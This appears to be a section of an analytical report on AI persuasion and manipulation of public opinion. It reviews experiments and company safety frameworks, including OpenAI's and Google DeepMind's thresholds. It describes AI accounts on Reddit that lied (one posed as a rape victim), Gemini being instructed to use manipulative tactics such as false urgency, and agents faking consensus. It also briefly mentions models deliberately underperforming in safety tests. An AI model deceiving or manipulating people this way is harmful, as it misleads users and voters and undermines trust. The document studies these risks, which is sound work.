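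The reply rate is the most useful of these figures, because it comes from a real campaign and is close to the Yale result. If everyone who replied shifted by 12 points, the average shift across all the voters contacted would be 0.2 points. The election results are much weaker evidence. The spending was on AI-generated advertisements, so it shows little about chatbots that argue with voters. Many things affect an election at once, and a polling error of four points could easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. Polls would also already include anyone a campaign had won over by then.

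Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first threat report, which covered five covert operations. None scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the report dates from 2024 and has the same gaps as the later reports that the 2026 edition uses.

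Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, takes a less settled view. Writing for the research organisation Forethought, Linch places AI's persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional persuader, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments. But the essay also describes a field test that suggests AI can persuade people outside the lab. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of human users did. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in an OpenAI test in which contractors rated written arguments of the same kind.

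The accounts in Zurich's Reddit test lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic because of the lying, since a real manipulator would lie too. The study shows that AI can persuade people who are neither paid nor aware of an experiment. It doesn't show that AI can attract an audience, because members of this forum come looking for arguments. The result is therefore consistent with the Yale test, since AI persuades people who are already listening but most people aren't listening.

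### Personas and everyday chatbots

Some researchers expect AI to get around this limit. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, describes one way in its preliminary report of July 2026. The panel, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, warns that AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) could run influence operations continuously. The agents could coordinate many invented people, join online communities and create a false impression of agreement, which the panel calls synthetic consensus.

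If this worked, it would weaken the bottleneck argument, because winning followers and trust also takes labour, which agents could do cheaply. Forum members would hear the message from apparent acquaintances rather than from an advertisement. So far the evidence is more about what agents could do than what they have achieved. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they convinced anyone, but this doubt is based on impression rather than measurement.

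The other route is the chatbots people already use. By the panel's count, more than a billion people talk to conversational AI every week. They start the conversations themselves, so whoever shapes the answers pays nothing to reach them. This helps the companies that build chatbots more than an outside campaign, but outsiders may have some influence through the text that models learn from. The panel cites a 37-country study which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. The study covers what models write, not whether their users come to agree.

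People may also resist persuasion less when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion with an AI, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. Some believed the AI was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince it. Chen and colleagues had a chatbot argue about immigration and found no such difference between introducing it as a human and introducing it as an AI. People may defend their political views more readily than their opinions about exercise. If so, everyday chatbots could have more influence over minor choices than over votes.

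### The UN panel on information and democracy

The UN panel reached more alarming conclusions than the 2026 edition, although the two reports came only five months apart and Bengio led both groups. The panel describes a threat to the "shared reality" that democratic debate requires. Besides synthetic consensus, it names the liar's dividend and "epistemic erosion", a gradual loss of the collective ability to tell truth from falsehood. It wants governments to focus less on individual pieces of content and more on the systems that target and amplify them. It also cites an OECD assessment that found few of 23 countries had strategies against disinformation.

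The panel reports that researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024. In one case, automated phone calls used a clone of a sitting head of state's voice to urge people not to vote in a primary. The panel also describes Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election over digital interference. One contested factor was a finding that a platform had shown one candidate's content more often than a rival's, which the platform disputes. This concerns the platform's ranking algorithm, and the International AI Safety Report mostly leaves such algorithms out of its scope.

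In one passage the panel states that AI-generated deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections in documented cases. It is more cautious when it describes those cases, noting that some experts attribute them to AI-enabled interference and others contest this. It also cites an experiment in which a model trained to persuade moved opposition voters by up to 25 points, but that is another laboratory result. The panel describes what circulated during the elections but doesn't estimate how many votes it changed.

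## How company safety frameworks treat the same risk

The Report's experts weigh evidence and leave the decisions to governments. A safety framework sets out rules that a company writes for its own decisions. The company chooses abilities that could cause severe harm, tests its models for them and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. The experts can discuss manipulation at length while calling the evidence of real-world effects limited, but a company reading the same studies has to decide whether that evidence justifies holding back a product.

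### OpenAI's persuasion thresholds

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models that act autonomously. It graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with its safeguards on, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. For persuasion, the grade depended on what kind of human persuasion a model could reproduce at almost no cost:

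| Level | Human equivalent | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact |
| Medium | A typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Help for scams, marketing and political campaigns, like a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
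| Critical | No equivalent: content that gets almost anyone to act against their own interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets |

A survey experiment can test for the first two levels but can't easily test for the third, because OpenAI did not define a change agent, and someone who persuades a whole country does so partly through fame and an audience. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. By April 2025 its recent models had reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The later finding that AI out-persuades champion debaters in written argument puts models above the human standard for medium, but does not show whether any has reached high.

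Safety frameworks rarely covered persuasion at the time. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared OpenAI's framework with those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The threats METR listed as common to all three included biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models and automated AI research, but not persuasion. In April 2024 Anthropic published research on measuring how persuasive its models were. In its October 2024 policy, the company acknowledged the potential risk but set no threshold, because it did not think persuasion was well enough understood.

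### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed the category on 15 April 2025. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
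- **Severe:** the harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could achieve the same result, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is immediate, or nothing feasible can undo it.

OpenAI said that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. The most likely is severity, because a change of opinion rarely causes deaths directly. Persuasion may also fail the last criterion, because opinions can change back, although an election result is much harder to reverse. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions at a "systemic or societal level". Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators.

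OpenAI now addresses this risk through other policies. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. Its usage rules ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators look for influence operations among its users. The company also sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where a piece of content came from. None of these measures obliges OpenAI to measure how persuasive a new model is before release, or to delay the release if the result is worrying.

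OpenAI's 2025 framework also has "research categories" for abilities, such as deliberately underperforming in safety tests, that miss the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing better tests for these abilities and to sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. It did not make persuasion a research category either. The framework includes persuasion only as part of another research category, long-range autonomy, which covers models that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction and trick people along the way if necessary.

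### The EU code and Google DeepMind's threshold

Three months later, in July 2025, the European Union took the opposite course by publishing a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice that names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks signatories must assess. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and loss of control over a model. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

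That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its own framework, announcing a "critical capability level", its term for a capability threshold, for models with powerful manipulative abilities. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company had also developed new tests with human participants. By November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation as one of four risk domains.

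The current wording comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). To reach the threshold, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by interacting with people in settings the company has identified as high-stakes. This must also result in "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. An experiment can test the first condition, which concerns the model, but the second depends on who uses the model, on whom and how often, which no experiment with volunteers can establish.

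If a model approaches the threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is and draws up a response plan. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company may release it externally only after an internal body judges the remaining risk acceptable, based on a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient). The body can consider whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so the requirement could weaken if a competitor releases such a model first.

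Google DeepMind also recommends protecting such a model from theft at what it calls security level 2+, which is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals but not the most capable states. It considers costlier protection unjustified because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself. It calls the threshold "exploratory" and expects it may change substantially. In April 2026 it added a lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction to catch significant but not severe harm, but it has no equivalent for manipulation.

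### A test with 10,101 people

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Google DeepMind researchers (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), gives the most detailed account of how a company might test for the threshold. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investments and one on dietary supplements.

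As in the earlier experiments, participants rated their views before and after. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. Two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. For one group, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it to use specific manipulative tactics. For the other, they gave it the same kind of goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone. The third group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

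| Outcome, compared with reading the cards | Public policy | Investments | Supplements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved further towards the side they already favoured | More often with AI | More often with AI, most of all with manipulative instructions | Less often with AI that had no manipulative instructions |
| Switched sides | More often with AI | More often with AI | More often only with manipulative instructions |
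| Signed a petition or asked to see an adviser | More often with AI | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gave or staked money | No clear difference | More often with AI | No clear difference |

The cards were themselves one-sided, so comparing the AI with them is a demanding test that measures what a conversation adds to ordinary persuasive text. It also makes topics harder to compare, because the supplement cards, which participants believed were focus group reviews, were unusually persuasive and gave the AI more to beat. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics may also have made it duller, and participants found it more repetitive on that topic. Results differed by country as well as by topic, mainly between India and the other two countries, so a company that tested only political persuasion in Britain would learn little about financial advice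 in India.

The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and invented urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet there was no clear difference in how often the two versions changed people's minds about policy. A company therefore can't test a new model just by having software check its conversations for these tactics, and also needs thousands of people to take part.

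Participants were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A model may also use guilt because someone is already resisting, in which case the guilt would reflect the failure to persuade rather than cause it.

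The study has limits that matter particularly for public opinion. Like most of the earlier experiments, it counts any change of belief as a success, whether or not the model manipulated anyone. For ethical reasons, the experiments could not do real harm. They also covered only models that talk to people directly, not models that write content for an influence operation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) presents the method on Google DeepMind's behalf as a way to measure manipulation "in the real world". King adds a caveat that describes the study better, which is that behaviour in the laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

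### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to meet legal requirements, including a Californian law on frontier AI and the EU code. The document lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it broadly enough to include influence operations and election interference. It also sets a lower bar for severity than the Preparedness Framework. A risk can count if a model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

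OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It also does not yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be, though it does so for the other risks. It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation risks better than testing the model beforehand. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework, which leaves out persuasion, is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI recognises manipulation as a systemic risk where regulators require it to, but no score on a persuasion test would stop a release under either document.

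### What the Report says about frameworks and safeguards

The *International AI Safety Report* covers company frameworks mainly in its November 2025 update on technical safeguards and risk management. The experts counted 12 companies with frameworks, more than double the number at the start of the year. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The frameworks focus mainly on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, though some companies consider additional risks. The experts did not list manipulation among these, and did not discuss OpenAI's decision to drop it from its framework or Google DeepMind's decision to add it.

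Their general criticisms nevertheless apply to manipulation. They wrote that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities with real-world effects, so readers often have to infer from a company's response how much risk it accepts. They also noted that many of the measures are voluntary and cited a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold illustrates the first problem because it refers to harm at a severe scale without stating how many people's beliefs would have to change, or by how much, to cause it.

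A threshold is useful only if a company has safeguards to apply when a model reaches it. The 2026 edition found mixed evidence for all the proposed safeguards. Developers could train models to make only true statements, but someone has to define truth, and the training can reward deception that is harder to detect. True statements can also mislead, as Costello and colleagues found when a model restricted to accurate arguments still raised belief in conspiracy theories. Developers could instead train models to protect users' autonomy or wellbeing. That requires choosing between what users want in the moment and what they would want after reflection, and a company that profits from engagement has a reason to prefer the first.

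Monitoring has a similar problem, since software cannot flag manipulation unless someone defines it. The developer also needs to see what the model writes, and cannot do so once people run the model on their own computers.

Measures that protect the audience did no better. The experts found that labelling content as AI-generated had not proved effective against manipulation. They found little evidence that education or AI literacy helps, and people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as likely to be deceived. They also warned that strict limits could make AI less useful, for instance for teaching, because a good tutor also has to change people's minds.

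### Should manipulation have a threshold?

The main argument against a threshold is that the harm is not severe enough. Companies have limited staff for testing, and a model that helps someone build a biological weapon could kill thousands of people in one event. Supporters of a threshold can reply that this conclusion follows from OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, injuries and financial losses. An election stolen through manipulation would not count, however serious its consequences. The EU code and OpenAI's own 2026 document avoid this problem by treating damage to democratic processes as a harm in itself.

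The Report's evidence supports the sceptics on the facts, but it cannot settle how the risk should be defined. The Report documents no case in which AI manipulation caused harm on the scale of OpenAI's criterion, and it finds limited evidence of real-world effects in general. A lack of past harm does not by itself rule out a threshold, since companies set thresholds for biological weapons without waiting for an attack. But the path from a working weapon to mass death is short and well understood, whereas a persuasive chatbot would damage a democracy only through several uncertain steps.

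The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a weaker objection, because researchers can test persuasion more directly than most dangerous abilities, as the Report's table of experiments shows. They cannot ethically let volunteers build a weapon. The experts do warn in the 2026 edition that tests may over- or underestimate persuasive effects, and the differences between topics and countries in Google DeepMind's study support this warning.

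Converting the result into a threshold is harder. A 12-point shift in a survey doesn't correspond to a fixed number of votes or amount of damage, so any cut-off would be partly arbitrary. Repeating an experiment with thousands of people for every model would also be slow and expensive, and OpenAI said in 2025 that frequent releases require automated tests. This may have influenced its decision on persuasion, although OpenAI did not say so. A company could reduce the cost by testing only models that differ substantially from their predecessors, as Google DeepMind does for its thresholds in general.

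The third objection is that a test of a model cannot capture harm that depends on distribution. An influence operation needs accounts and an audience, and a company can look for those only after release. This is OpenAI's reason for preferring monitoring, and the Report's evidence supports this objection better than the other two. In the Yale field test, almost all of the cost of persuading people came from finding people to talk to, so a larger audience would have changed the total effect much more than a more persuasive model would.

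But the argument applies less well to two cases. The first is when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run the model. The company can then no longer monitor most uses, so a test before release is its last chance to act. The second is when a popular chatbot favours one side, whether by design or through flawed training, because it already has an audience. Google DeepMind's tests cover this second case, since they measure how a model affects the person talking to it. Monitoring for suspicious accounts would miss it because the users would be doing nothing wrong.

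The Report's evidence justifies regular testing more clearly than a fixed point at which a company must hold a model back. Models' ability to persuade is measurable and has grown, but nobody has shown how much of it would cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's exploratory threshold roughly fits this evidence, provided the company publishes the results and eventually specifies the scale of harm it means. OpenAI's research categories would fit too, since they are for abilities that need better tests before OpenAI can set a threshold, but the company has not explained why it leaves persuasion out of them.
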